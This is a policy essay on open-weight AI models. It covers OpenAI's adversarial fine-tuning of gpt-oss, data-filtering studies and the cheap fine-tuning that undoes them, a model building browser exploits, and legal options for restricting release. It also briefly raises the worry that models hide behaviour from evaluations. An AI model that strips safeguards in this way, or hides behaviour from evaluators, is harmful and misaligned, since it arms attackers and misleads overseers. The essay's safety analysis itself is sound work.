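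Newer evidence counts against that second judgment. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, October 2026) reports a controlled test of GLM 5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. The model built working attacks on six versions of Firefox, at about $1,000 each, from security fixes that the browser's developers had published but not yet delivered to users. Skilled people could already do this, but they are scarce. A closed model might manage it too, though its developer can ban a customer it catches. The open model adds a cheap way to build these attacks that no model developer can observe. Browser makers can reduce the danger by delivering fixes sooner after publishing them, so the added danger also depends on how quickly they adapt.

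Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that the method alone isn't enough to decide whether to release a model. It doesn't include a comparison of the added danger with the benefits, and it can't cover dangers that nobody has thought of.

### OpenAI tries to make its own model dangerous

Before OpenAI released its gpt-oss models in August 2025, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues trained copies of the larger one to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking (*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, 2025). They assumed an attacker with expert staff and at least a million dollars for computing, who could improve an existing model but not build a similar one from scratch.

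They compared the modified model's results with those of open models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, and of o3, a closed OpenAI model. OpenAI had rated o3 below "High", the level at which a model could give a novice meaningful help in making a known biological threat. On OpenAI's own biology tests, the modified model scored one point higher than o3 on one test and lower on the others. On tests run with SecureBio, a non-profit, it did about as well as o3 on average and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek's R1. The modified model still fell well short of human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures.

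The extra training barely improved the model's hacking. It scored below o3 on every test, and neither model could get through any of five simulated networks without hints. Most of its failures were general, such as managing time badly or abandoning a promising approach too soon.

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's safety advisers reviewed the work and agreed that the model had not reached the High capability threshold. On most of the biology tests, at least one existing open model scored about as well as gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release added little danger.

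OpenAI was judging its own product, but one weakness in the comparison worked against its conclusion. The team gave special training only to gpt-oss, so the rival open models looked weaker than an attacker could have made them, and the comparison exaggerated what gpt-oss added. Other weaknesses favoured OpenAI's conclusion, since the training sets were fairly small, the tools were simple, and most of the tests used harmless stand-ins for dangerous tasks. An attacker with better data might have got further.

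The study sets a good example for other developers, but few seem to have followed it. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, a paper from August 2026, notes that its authors knew of only one frontier open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported such tests before release. The study's reassuring result is also out of date, because open models are now much more capable. The modified gpt-oss was fairly safe because it wasn't very capable. If it had been, nothing in it would have stopped an attacker from misusing it.

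Wallace and colleagues also warned against looking only at marginal risk. If each new open model raised an attacker's chance of success by 2 percentage points over the one before, every developer could truthfully say that its own release added little, but ten releases would raise the chance by 20 points. A law that compared each model only with the previous open one might never stop any of them.

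### Leaving the dangerous knowledge out

Safeguards added at the end of training are easy to undo, so developers might do better never to teach the model the dangerous material. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested this by training several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch. They trained some on ordinary text and others on the same text after software had removed documents that seemed to concern dangerous biology. The strictest filter removed 8 to 9 percent of the documents, and filtering took less than 1 percent of the computing needed for training.

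Like many biological evaluations, the team's tested knowledge, in this case of related but harmless facts. On one form of the test, the filtered models did no better than guessing, while their general knowledge was unaffected. The team then tried to teach them the missing biology. The filtering withstood up to 10,000 training steps on about 300 million tokens of relevant text, whereas attackers could usually undo earlier safeguards within several hundred steps.

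Filtering did not stop the models from using dangerous information if someone gave it to them, so a model with a search engine could look up what it had never learned. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person could search for the same information without the model. But the model might still help by explaining it.

Ten thousand steps would cost little to run. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) estimates that undoing the *Deep Ignorance* filter would cost less than $100 for someone who had suitable text and knew how to train a model. The paper also reports an experiment on models that predict the properties of proteins. Leaving viral proteins out of the training data made the models worse at tasks involving viruses and had little effect on other tasks. Restoring the lost ability cost about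 $80 for the largest model, which had 3 billion parameters. The cost rose with model size, so it would probably be higher for a frontier model, but nobody has measured by how much.

Other researchers doubt that filtering provides even this much protection. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, retested the *Deep Ignorance* models under different conditions. The filtered model's advantage disappeared in one comparison and reversed in another. These were short runs of 293 training updates, so they don't show what would happen over 10,000. They do show that a filter's apparent strength can depend on how someone tests it. *TamperBench*, a project to standardise such tests, describes a wider pattern in which developers of safeguards report resistance to thousands of steps and independent testers then break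 them in several hundred. (Rosati and colleagues could run their test because O'Brien's team had published its models, which is a point in favour of openness.)

Developers may be able to improve on filtering. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) removed text about a subject and also suppressed the subject during training. They used medicine as a harmless substitute for dangerous knowledge. To catch up, their 1-billion-parameter model needed more than 20 times as much medical text as a model with filtering alone. If the same ratio applied to the *Deep Ignorance* models, an attack costing $100 would instead cost $2,000, which would deter a curious teenager but not a terrorist group.

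The evidence from a commercial model is discouraging. OpenAI roughly halved some of the biology-related data used to train gpt-oss, and the model still did about as well on biology tests as a similar OpenAI model trained on the full amount. Halving the data is much weaker than removing it, so this doesn't refute O'Brien and colleagues, but it does mean that a regulator shouldn't be satisfied with a developer's statement that it filtered the data. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) reasonably argues that filtering is still safer than relying on safeguards added afterwards. Filtering is worth doing because it costs little, but so far it doesn't show that an otherwise dangerous model is safe to publish.

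### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot tried something similar with hacking. K3.1 Pro is a further-trained version of Kimi K3, according to the launch post on Moonshot's Kimi website. *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026) reports that the company removed cyber-related material from the training data and practice tasks but kept general coding skills. The removal cut the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 percent to 81 percent (Constantin, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, 2026). Kimi K3 had scored 33 percent.

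Without the removal, the score would have risen by 57.5 points from one model to the next. It rose by 48 points instead, so Moonshot prevented about a sixth of the increase. Most of the improvement presumably came from skills the company wanted to keep. A model that is better at reading code, finding bugs and working through a long task will also be better at hacking. Dangerous biology may be easier to leave out because more of it consists of specific facts. K3.1 Pro also started from Kimi K3, so it probably retained any hacking knowledge already in K3.

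Moonshot said it aimed not to publish weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". This standard measures marginal risk against the best closed models. It is lenient because an open model could equal the best closed model and still meet it, even though the closed model's developer can refuse requests and ban customers. K3.1 Pro added no danger by this standard, but it added a great deal compared with Kimi K3.

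Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, praised the company's frankness but noted that nobody outside it could check the figures before the weights came out. AISI's later tests suggest that the published model is still good at hacking, although it did not complete the hardest of the new networks. It is also very large. Kimi K3 had 2.8 trillion parameters, which take up more than a terabyte even when compressed, so hardly anyone will run K3.1 Pro at home. The size will keep many amateurs from using it, but a gang could still run it on rented servers.

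### Known misuse, and how firmly it points to open models

Fake sexual images are still the clearest case, and the link to open models is strong because people share the modified image models. The evidence about hacking is thinner. In July 2025, Ukraine's computer emergency response team, CERT-UA, described malware that used Qwen2.5-Coder, an open-weight model from Alibaba, to write commands for infected computers. There is little doubt about the model, because the malware contained its name, but CERT-UA had only moderate confidence that the Russian group APT28 was responsible. Open release probably added little risk in this case, since a competent hacker could have written the commands, and the malware reached the model through a hosting service that could have blocked its access.

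A month later, the security company ESET announced that it had found ransomware built around the smaller gpt-oss model. ESET had identified the model correctly, but the ransomware turned out to be a prototype made by researchers at New York University rather than by criminals.

Serious vulnerability disclosures surged in October 2026, which some people called "Black October". The surge led Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, to ask whether he had underestimated their danger in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026). The disclosures are weak evidence against open models in particular, because a report of a flaw doesn't show that anyone has exploited it and seldom reveals whether an open model, a closed model or a person found it.

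Developers of closed models can read their logs, catch customers misusing a model and publish what they find, as OpenAI has done. Nobody has such logs for an open model running on a private machine. Open models could therefore be involved in much more crime than has been confirmed, so the small number of confirmed cases is only weak evidence that such crime is rare.

### How far behind are open models?

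Most estimates of the lag between open and closed models are based on when a closed model first reached an open model's score. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, compared scores on a general index of ability. Epoch AI, a research group, has its own index, and Mozilla used data on how long a task a model can complete. AISI has a separate estimate for cybersecurity, as does Epoch in Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

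| Source | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka | General ability, best open model (Kimi K3.1 Pro), 3 December 2026 | 93 days |
| Raschka | General ability, best American open model (Amazon Ergo), 3 December 2026 | 177 days |
| Epoch AI | General ability, average since January 2026 | 4 months |
| Mozilla | Length of task, 2026 | About 4.4 months |
| Barry | Cybersecurity, GLM-5.3, October 2026 | 6–7 months |
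| AISI | Cybersecurity, July 2026 | 4–7 months |

AISI's December results suggest that its July estimate still roughly holds. The gap in cybersecurity was 6 to 10 months for most of 2025, so it has probably narrowed. The trend in general ability is less clear. By Raschka's measure, Meta's Llama 3.1 was only 71 days behind in 2024, and DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in January 2025. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out, and the lag grows by a day each day until someone publishes a better open model.

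The estimated lag also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, found that open models lagged by 4 to 6 months on public tests but 8 to 10 months on private ones. One likely explanation is that some developers of open models train for the public tests. If so, the shorter estimates understate the lag.

### Time to prepare

If a closed model shows a dangerous new ability in hacking, defenders should expect a downloadable model to match it about four to seven months later. AISI describes this gap as advance notice. If defenders fixed 15 percent of the remaining security holes each month, 44 percent of the original holes would still be open when the weights appeared after five months' notice, compared with 72 percent after two months' notice.

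The notice is most useful if defenders can use the closed model in the meantime. Kapoor and colleagues judged the risk from automated flaw-finding to be low, assuming that defenders would keep better access to the best tools. Closed developers can help make that true by giving software companies early access. If they give it only to a few large companies, everyone else must wait for the open model, which attackers will get on the same day.

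A seven-month lag gives a browser maker a reasonable chance to prepare, because a software company can write and ship a fix in weeks. But new vaccines and better checks on orders for synthetic DNA usually take much longer than seven months, so the same lag may be nearly useless against a pathogen.

The delay could change, since it depends on companies such as Moonshot continuing to publish their best models. In October, China proposed export controls that could restrict some AI hacking tools. Raschka also points out that closed labs may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. A government that tests models before release could therefore get more warning than the public does.

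The lag also limits how much time one company can give defenders by withholding its weights. Raschka puts the leading American open model about three months behind the leading Chinese one. If Moonshot had not released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, defenders might have gained about three months, or less if another Chinese developer was close behind. Several other developers, in at least two countries, would also have had to withhold their weights for defenders to gain much more time.

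## How could a law restrict open release?

*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out that nobody can recall a model's weights once they are released, so a law on open release has to apply mainly before release. Lawmakers' options range from monitoring what developers publish to imprisoning them for publishing it, and the table lists these options from lightest to heaviest.

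| Tool | Whom it binds | When it applies | What triggers it | Easiest way round it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | A government agency | After release | A notable new model | None needed |
| Testing before release | The developer | Before publication | Usually a compute threshold | Train just below the threshold |
| Staged release | The developer | Between first access and publication | Results from the earlier stage | Leak the weights |
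| Duties on hosts | Download sites and cloud companies | On upload, or when a customer rents computing | A regulator's list, or signs of misuse | Use file-sharing networks and private machines |
| Purchasing limits | Government agencies and their suppliers | When they sign a contract | The developer's country | Sell a renamed copy |
| Export controls | Whoever sends chips, weights or access abroad | Before the transfer | A technical threshold and the destination | Smuggle chips, or publish the weights if the rule exempts that |
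| Licensing | The developer | Before publication | An application, judged on test results | Publish from another country |
| Criminal ban | Anyone who publishes a covered model | At publication | Proof that the model meets the definition | Publish anonymously or from abroad |

### Watching and testing

In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, part of the US Commerce Department, recommended the lightest option, which was for the government to collect evidence, evaluate it and be ready to act. The agency found too little evidence either to justify restricting open weights or to rule out restrictions permanently.

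Monitoring costs developers nothing, but the agency can only warn people. CNAS (2026), a Washington national security think tank, proposed that the Commerce Department publish a security assessment of each advanced Chinese system within 72 hours of its release. One attempt at AISI's Zero Energy range can take most of two days, so 72 hours would be enough for one round of tests but not for much fine-tuning, which a serious attacker would have time to do. The assessment would still give defenders a rough idea of the risk.

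A law could require developers to test a model before releasing it. S. 2938 would require this for both open and closed models, but no test result would block a release. For an open model, testers also need to remove the safeguards and fine-tune it first, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, because attackers won't use the unmodified version.

In July 2026 the technology industry campaigned for open weights because officials were hinting at export controls on Chinese models. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* agreed with the industry that a ban would be "a terrible idea" but said the campaign had gone too far. It argued that open models also pose foreseeable risks, and that their developers, like anyone else, should have to reduce those risks to an acceptable level. The principle is hard to fault, but in practice the duty is heavier for the developer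 of an open model, who has to find mistakes before release because they can't be corrected afterward.

### Europe's partial exemption

The EU's AI Act exempts open-source developers from some requirements. Article 53 normally requires the developer of a general-purpose model to write technical documentation for regulators and supply information to companies that build on the model. A developer is exempt from both requirements if it publishes the model's weights, and information about the model's architecture and use, under a free and open-source licence. It must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data.

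The exemption does not cover models with systemic risk, whose developers have the same duties whether or not they publish the weights. The Act therefore relaxes its rules only for open models that are probably harmless.

ComplexDiscovery's *Open Weights, Open Questions* notes that definitions of full openness vary, and that most open-weight developers withhold some or all of their training recipe. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines define "free and open-source" narrowly. A licence doesn't qualify if it forbids commercial use or requires large companies to ask for permission, as Meta's Llama licences do. A developer that charges for the model also loses the open-source exemption.

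The Act covers foreign developers who offer their models in Europe. If a developer clearly excludes Europe, the guidelines transfer its duties to whoever builds the model into a product and sells it there. A Chinese lab with no European business could still ignore the Commission, which would have to pressure European hosts and customers instead.

### Who answers for a modified copy?

Many people who download a model modify it, so a law has to decide who is responsible for the modified copy. Under SB 1047, anyone who fine-tuned a model enough to create a new covered model, which took at least 3 × 10^25 operations, took on a developer's duties. A copy fine-tuned with less compute was a "covered model derivative" and remained the original developer's responsibility, even if somebody had removed its safeguards.

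Attackers would rarely have used enough compute to approach the bill's threshold for fine-tuning. Fine-tuning a model that uses a trillion parameters for each token on 300 million tokens, the number used in the *Deep Ignorance* attacks, would take 6 × 10^12 × 3 × 10^8 = 1.8 × 10^21 operations, less than a ten-thousandth of that threshold. The original developer would therefore have been responsible for nearly every dangerous copy.

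SB 1047's ban on risky releases also covered derivatives, so the developer of an open model would have had to show that the risk was reasonable even after other people had removed the safeguards that made the model refuse harmful requests. The bill did not ban open weights, but it came close to doing so for models with very dangerous abilities.

The bill's shutdown duty was much less strict, applying only to copies that the developer controlled. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection assured open-source users that their downloads would "not contain an immutable kill switch". Requiring a switch in downloaded copies would have been pointless, since users could delete it. But this limit also meant that, in an emergency, the duty could not stop an open model once users had downloaded it.

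Under the European guidelines, whoever modifies a model becomes its provider, with a provider's duties, if the modification uses more than a third of the compute that trained the original. For a model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations, the threshold is about 6.7 × 10^25 operations, more than twice the threshold in SB 1047.

Hacker and Holweg argue in *The regulation of fine-tuning* that responsibility should depend on both compute and whether the change introduced or amplified a risk. They would treat anyone who made a substantial change as the "manufacturer" under the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, who may have to pay for harm caused by defects. Someone who removes a model's safeguards on a rented machine could then be responsible, which seems fair if that person can be identified.

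They also suggest keeping an unmodified copy of the original model and testing it when something goes wrong. If the copy doesn't show the fault, they would blame whoever made the changes. This test works well for their own examples, such as a chatbot that picks up false accusations from its fine-tuning data, but it gives the wrong answer for dangerous abilities. The original model would refuse to help with a cyberattack, so the test would clear its developer even though the model already had the ability.

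### Releasing in stages

In 2019 OpenAI published its language model GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months, with the largest last, and looked for misuse between releases. A law could require a similar staged release. The developer would first offer a new model only through its own service, then publish the weights some months later if nothing had gone badly wrong. Customers would find problems that testers had missed, and the developer could still switch the model off.

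An article in Just Security opposes export controls on open models because they would be porous and disrupt innovation. It proposes instead to assess each model's risk and then choose an appropriate way to release it. Staged release fits that approach, since a harmless model could go through the stages quickly or skip them.

One developer's waiting period protects people only for as long as its lead over other open models lasts.

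The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* (2026) proposes giving AI labs antitrust protection in return for releasing more open models. The leading American labs want a safe harbour from antitrust law so that they can cooperate against theft and distillation without being accused of colluding. A lab that claimed this protection would have to publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, once the models had passed independent risk evaluations. Businesses could then plan around American models, which so far have been released as one-offs.

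A lab that earns its money from closed models has little reason to want its open models to pass the evaluations. If a failure excused it from publishing, it might keep the antitrust protection and release nothing. Congress could require the lab to publish an older or weaker model instead. A lab that did want to publish might look for a lenient evaluator, so someone other than the lab should probably choose the evaluator.

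### Hosting sites and cloud companies

Many people get open models from a few large sites, the best known being Hugging Face. A law could require these sites to remove certain models on notice, much as copyright law leads websites to remove pirated films. The sites would need a regulator to list the models, because they can't test every upload for dangerous abilities. Comparing uploads with the listed models' files wouldn't be enough, because compressing a model or fine-tuning it slightly changes its files.

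File-sharing networks would still carry the weights. Even a model as large as Kimi K3 fits on an ordinary hard disk, though the download would be slow.

A cloud company that runs an open model for customers, such as Kimi K3.1 Pro, can refuse requests and ban customers, just as the developer of a closed model can. A legal duty to do so might have stopped the malware that CERT-UA found in 2025. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) argues that policymakers should abandon export controls that don't work and recognise that firms providing access to models are often best placed to deal with misuse. CNAS wants the Commerce Department to set standards for how cloud companies test models from untrusted developers.

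SB 1047 would have required cloud companies with large clusters to check customers renting enough computing to train a covered model. The company would have had to record who the customer was and what the computing was for, assess whether the customer meant to train such a model, keep the records for seven years, and be able to shut the training down. These checks might have caught someone training a frontier model in secret, but they would have missed someone who rented a few machines to run an open model or remove its safeguards. A lower threshold would catch some of those people, but it would also cover a huge number of ordinary customers.

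### Limits on what governments buy

Some US government departments already bar Chinese AI models, but private companies can use them, according to a CNBC report relayed by Slashdot. On 20 November 2026, two Republican US House committee chairmen, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, published a 50-page report on private companies' use of these models.

The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the Select Committee on China found that Chinese open-weight models are widely used across the American economy and that much of this use is hard to track. Companies adopt them because they are cheap, easy to customise and nearly as good as the best closed models. The chairmen conceded that no American open model competes at that price and performance. They described open release as a deliberate Chinese strategy to make other countries dependent, and warned that the models may behave differently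 in ways that ordinary evaluations miss.

Smalley (2026) reports in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* that the investigation focused on Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. The companies used Chinese open-weight models for customer assistance, coding and inventory. The chairmen want to bar Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and to build up American open models as an alternative.

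The chairmen compared the Chinese models to equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE. A House committee warned about that equipment in 2012, but small rural carriers kept buying it because it was affordable and worked, and Congress later had to fund its removal. The chairmen expect that removing Chinese models would also take years and cost taxpayers billions. The comparison is a reasonable argument for acting early, but it probably exaggerates how hard the models would be to remove later. Replacing Huawei equipment means sending people up towers, whereas a software company can often switch models by changing some code and repeating its tests. The warning about hidden behaviour is more worrying, because a company can't tell what a model will do by reading its weights.

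A government purchasing rule can affect more than what the government buys. Section 889 of a 2018 defence law stops federal agencies from buying Huawei and ZTE equipment, and also from contracting with companies that rely on it, even for unrelated work. A similar rule for AI would force many software companies to choose between Chinese models and government customers. Some would try to avoid the choice by fine-tuning a Chinese model and selling it under another name, so the rule would need to make suppliers disclose which models their products are built on.

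Purchasing limits apply through government contracts, so they would not keep the weights from criminals. The limits address dependence on China and possible sabotage, which are separate from the danger that open weights help attackers.

On 2 December the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, asked lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight models, saying that companies in many sectors benefit from them, including through lower costs (Dille, 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*). The chairmen's own findings support the claim about costs. The disagreement is about whether the savings are worth the dependence, and business leaders have mostly thought they are. Jensen Huang, chief executive of Nvidia, whose chips run these models, said over the summer that "open-source models that are excellent should be used" (Just Security, 2026, *Test, Standardize,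 Restrict*).

### Where export controls still work

American export rules generally don't cover published technology, because a government can't keep information secret once anyone can download it. The Biden administration followed this principle in a January 2025 rule. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* describes the rule's worldwide licence requirement for the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and King & Spalding's *Department of Commerce Issues Export Controls on Advanced Computing Chips* explains that open-weight models were exempt. The Trump administration announced in May 2025, just before companies had to comply, that it was withdrawing the rule.

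An essay on LessWrong called the exemption *The Open-Weight Paradox*. A company might have needed a licence to send its weights to one foreign customer, but it could have published the same weights worldwide without one. The rule therefore relied on companies having commercial reasons to keep their best models closed, which most of the leading American companies do.

The Commerce Department could instead treat publication as an export. Its rules already do this for some computer files used to make guns when people post them online. But Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, opposed such controls on open weights in August 2025. Export Compliance Daily's *White House Official* (2025) quotes him as saying that America needed the best open models "for innovators to build on and for America to export".

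*How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that export controls can still work, "but only at the right chokepoints". A chokepoint is something that many people need and few can supply. Unpublished weights qualify because one company holds them, but once weights are published, many people can supply them. Access to a hosted model also qualifies, although the June 2026 order against Anthropic was a clumsy example because it ended up cutting off everyone.

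Controlling advanced chips is probably the best way to restrict open models made abroad, because the controls apply long before there are any weights to publish. Chinese developers had been able to rent chips overseas that they weren't allowed to buy. Since 19 November 2026, exporters have needed a licence for advanced chips used in data centres that provide "significant" computing to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

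According to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to 12 or more if it loses all its overseas computing. Moonshot may be overstating the effect, but some delay is plausible. If Moonshot's estimate is right, software companies would have about twice as long to prepare for each new model. Cutting off the computing would delay Moonshot's harmless models as much as its dangerous ones, and developers would look for ways around the restriction, such as smuggled chips, front companies and distillation. An article in Just Security concludes that export controls "may buy time" but no longer determine who leads in AI. Defenders could still use that time to fix their software.

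The government has also considered punishing particular companies. In July, Uren (2026) wrote in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* that the administration seemed certain to put some Chinese technology companies on the Entity List, which restricts American exports to named foreign organisations. By mid-October it had taken no such action over distillation, according to Zhou (2026) in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*. A listing would make it harder for Moonshot to obtain American technology, but Americans could still download its models. To restrict the models' use in the United States, the Commerce Department would need a power more like the one it used in 2024 to ban sales of antivirus software from the Russian company Kaspersky.

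### Licences and prison terms

Under a licensing law, nobody may publish a covered model until an official approves it. The developer has to supply the evidence, which counts against publication because it is hard to prove that a model lacks an ability. The regulator can approve a closed model, watch what happens and withdraw the licence if necessary, but withdrawing it achieves almost nothing once the weights are published. A careful official would therefore refuse in many doubtful cases.

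A regulator's refusal to license a model's open release should at least expire. If everyone can download a better model by December, withholding one that was dangerous to publish in January no longer protects anybody. A licensing law could require the regulator to review each refusal after about six months. In the United States, the law might also have to survive a free-speech challenge.

In March 2024, an action plan that the State Department commissioned from Gladstone AI, Harris's company, was released. It recommended that the government urgently consider outlawing the publication of powerful models' weights, with jail among the possible penalties. Kratsios later recalled that policymakers in Washington had been "debating a ban on open weight models" that year.

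*Where the Weight Lies* (Meyers, Tridgell and Sharma, 2026) examines what such a ban would look like and whether anyone could implement it. That depends on what the ban is supposed to achieve. A government could very likely stop large companies in its own territory from publishing new frontier models, because there are only a few of them, they have lawyers, and they would comply without anyone going to prison. It would have much less success stopping an employee from leaking the weights anonymously, and almost none stopping the thousands of people who might then pass them on. Prosecutors could charge a few of those people as a warning, but they would have to prove that each person's copy met the legal definition, and the model would still be available.

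### The weights that are already public

Most of these tools bind domestic developers, but many of the leading open-weight models are Chinese. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (March 2026) reported that most Chinese labs publish their models' code and weights, and that Alibaba's Qwen models formed the largest model ecosystem on Hugging Face.

A serious practical objection to an American restriction on open release is that the best American open model trails the best Chinese one. At present, a ban on American publication would take away little or nothing that attackers want, but it would take away the alternative for businesses that would rather not use a Chinese model. R Street Institute's *Model Panic* raises a good question about any such rule: whether restricting one provider controls a capability or only who can use it easily.

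According to an article in Lawfare, Z.ai released its open model GLM-5.2 in June, the day after the order against Anthropic, and promised customers access without borders. A day later, the city government of Rio de Janeiro published a model built on Qwen. Training a frontier model takes much longer than a day, so the order can't have caused Z.ai to build one. But Anthropic's foreign customers did have an alternative, though probably a weaker one.

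The objection is less persuasive for future models. If an American lab were about to publish a model well ahead of every Chinese one, stopping it would matter for some months. The objection also assumes that China will keep allowing open release, which its government has not decided.

On 16 October 2026 China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that they would cover the overseas deployment of models containing restricted technology, but not access through websites, apps or programming interfaces. (The American order in June did nearly the reverse by cutting off access to hosted models.) Technology that is already public would be exempt, and open-source exports would get simplified licensing. Kimi K3.1 Pro would therefore stay available, but Chinese officials might have some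 control over the release of its successor.

In July President Xi Jinping called for more open source and, in the same speech, for "security and controllability". Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, warns against reading too much into either call, and thinks the government wants both openness and control but has yet to decide how to balance them. In September China and the United States set up a dialogue on advanced AI and a channel for reporting incidents. An agreement between them not to publish the most dangerous models would largely answer the objection, but it would be far more ambitious than a reporting channel.

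If both governments restricted open weights, much of the harm would fall on other countries. CNAS's *A Closing Door on Open Weights?* treats this as a question of AI sovereignty, which broadly means a country's ability to use AI on its own terms. Rio could build its own model because Alibaba had published Qwen. With only closed models available, Rio would depend on a foreign company and that company's government, as Anthropic's foreign customers discovered in June.

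Sharma (2026), in *Open-Weight Diplomacy*, thinks open models create dependence too, because Chinese companies give the weights away, sell the services around them and end up with customers who rely on those services, as Huawei did in telecoms. The warning is fair for the services, but much less so for the weights. If Beijing stopped all open releases tomorrow, Rio would miss newer versions of Qwen but could keep running the one it has.

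## Is publishing model weights protected speech?

Harris told the Canadian committee that if it is illegal to publish instructions for a bioweapon, it should be illegal to publish a model that will write them. But publishing dangerous instructions is often legal in both Canada and the United States. A law against publishing weights would therefore need a separate justification, and an American law would probably face a First Amendment challenge. As of early December 2026, no American court appears to have decided whether weights are speech.

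### When is it a crime to publish bomb instructions?

Under 18 U.S.C. 842(p), the main American law on sharing weapons instructions, anyone who teaches people to make or use explosives or weapons of mass destruction, or distributes information about how to do so, can go to prison for up to 20 years. But prosecutors must show that the person intended the information to be used in a federal crime of violence, or knew that a recipient planned to use it that way. A chemist who explains explosives in a textbook without that intent or knowledge commits no crime under this law, even if a bomber later reads the book.

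A company that posts weights for anyone to download hardly ever has that intent, and it doesn't know which of its users is planning an attack. A version of this law written for models would apply to someone who fine-tuned a model for a terrorist group, but it would not apply to Moonshot.

Canadian prosecutors would usually rely on the general offence of counselling a crime. In R. v. Hamilton (2005), the Supreme Court of Canada considered the case of a man who had sold computer files that included bomb recipes. It held that the material must actively encourage a crime, not merely describe one. The seller must also intend the crime, or know of an unjustified risk that it is likely to follow. Canadian law is stricter than American law in that awareness of a risk can be enough, but a developer that encouraged nobody to commit a crime would still not be guilty of counselling.

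Governments sometimes rely on persuasion instead. In 2011 an American advisory board asked two scientific journals to leave out details of experiments that had made bird flu spread through the air between ferrets. The board changed its mind after seeing revised papers, and the journals published both the next year.

Harris's analogy therefore supports only a narrow law against publishing a model in order to help criminals. To justify anything broader, lawmakers would have to show that a model is more dangerous than instructions. They have a fairly good case, since a model can answer questions, correct a user's mistakes and, in hacking, carry out the attack itself. Being able to carry out an attack is also a reason to think that weights aren't speech.

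### Do weights express anything?

American courts faced a similar question in the 1990s, when export rules required a licence to publish encryption software. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student at Berkeley, wanted to publish his encryption program, Snuffle. In 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled that his source code was expressive. Source code is the version of a program that people write and read, and cryptographers use it to explain ideas. The panel did not rule on object code, the version that a computer runs. The Ninth Circuit then withdrew the ruling so that it could rehear the case, but it never reheard it, so the ruling is not binding. Other courts have still cited it widely, as Rozenshtein (2024) explains in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*.

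In a 2000 case brought by another professor, Peter Junger, the Sixth Circuit went further and treated all source code as speech. It compared code to a musical score, which most people can't read but musicians use to communicate.

Weights look more like object code. Rozenshtein, a law professor, points out that even a skilled engineer can't find meaning in a list of billions of numbers, and argues that weights mainly tell a machine what to do. In *Governing AI R&D*, a paper on how AI laws might fare in court, Mark and Scher (2025) also conclude that the First Amendment probably doesn't protect weights, though it probably does protect the code engineers write to train a model. They rely partly on the Ninth Circuit's refusal to protect object code, but the judges said only that they had no evidence about its expressive uses. In 2001 the Second Circuit presumed that object code could be speech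 when one programmer sends it to another. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance*, a page from MIRI, where Scher works, describes the analysis as a starting point on a subject outside the team's expertise.

Researchers learn from weights, although they need software to study them, and sharing weights for that purpose is much like sharing scientific data. Rozenshtein replies that people mostly use weights to run a model. That must be true of Kimi K3.1 Pro, but may not be of a small model that a university publishes so that others can check an experiment.

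A ruling in February 2026 would let a court treat those two releases differently. Defense Distributed, a Texas company, distributes files for 3D-printing guns, and New Jersey made it a crime to send such files to residents who aren't licensed gun manufacturers. In *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey* (2026), the Third Circuit held that the First Amendment covers code only if the use that the law restricts communicates ideas. Courts must consider what kind of code it is, who is sending it to whom, what it is for and what it communicates, if anything. Judge Cheryl Krause, who wrote the opinion, rejected the comparison between code and a musical score because code, unlike a score, can make something happen without expressing anything. She added that laws against distributing ransomware don't automatically violate programmers' freedom of expression.

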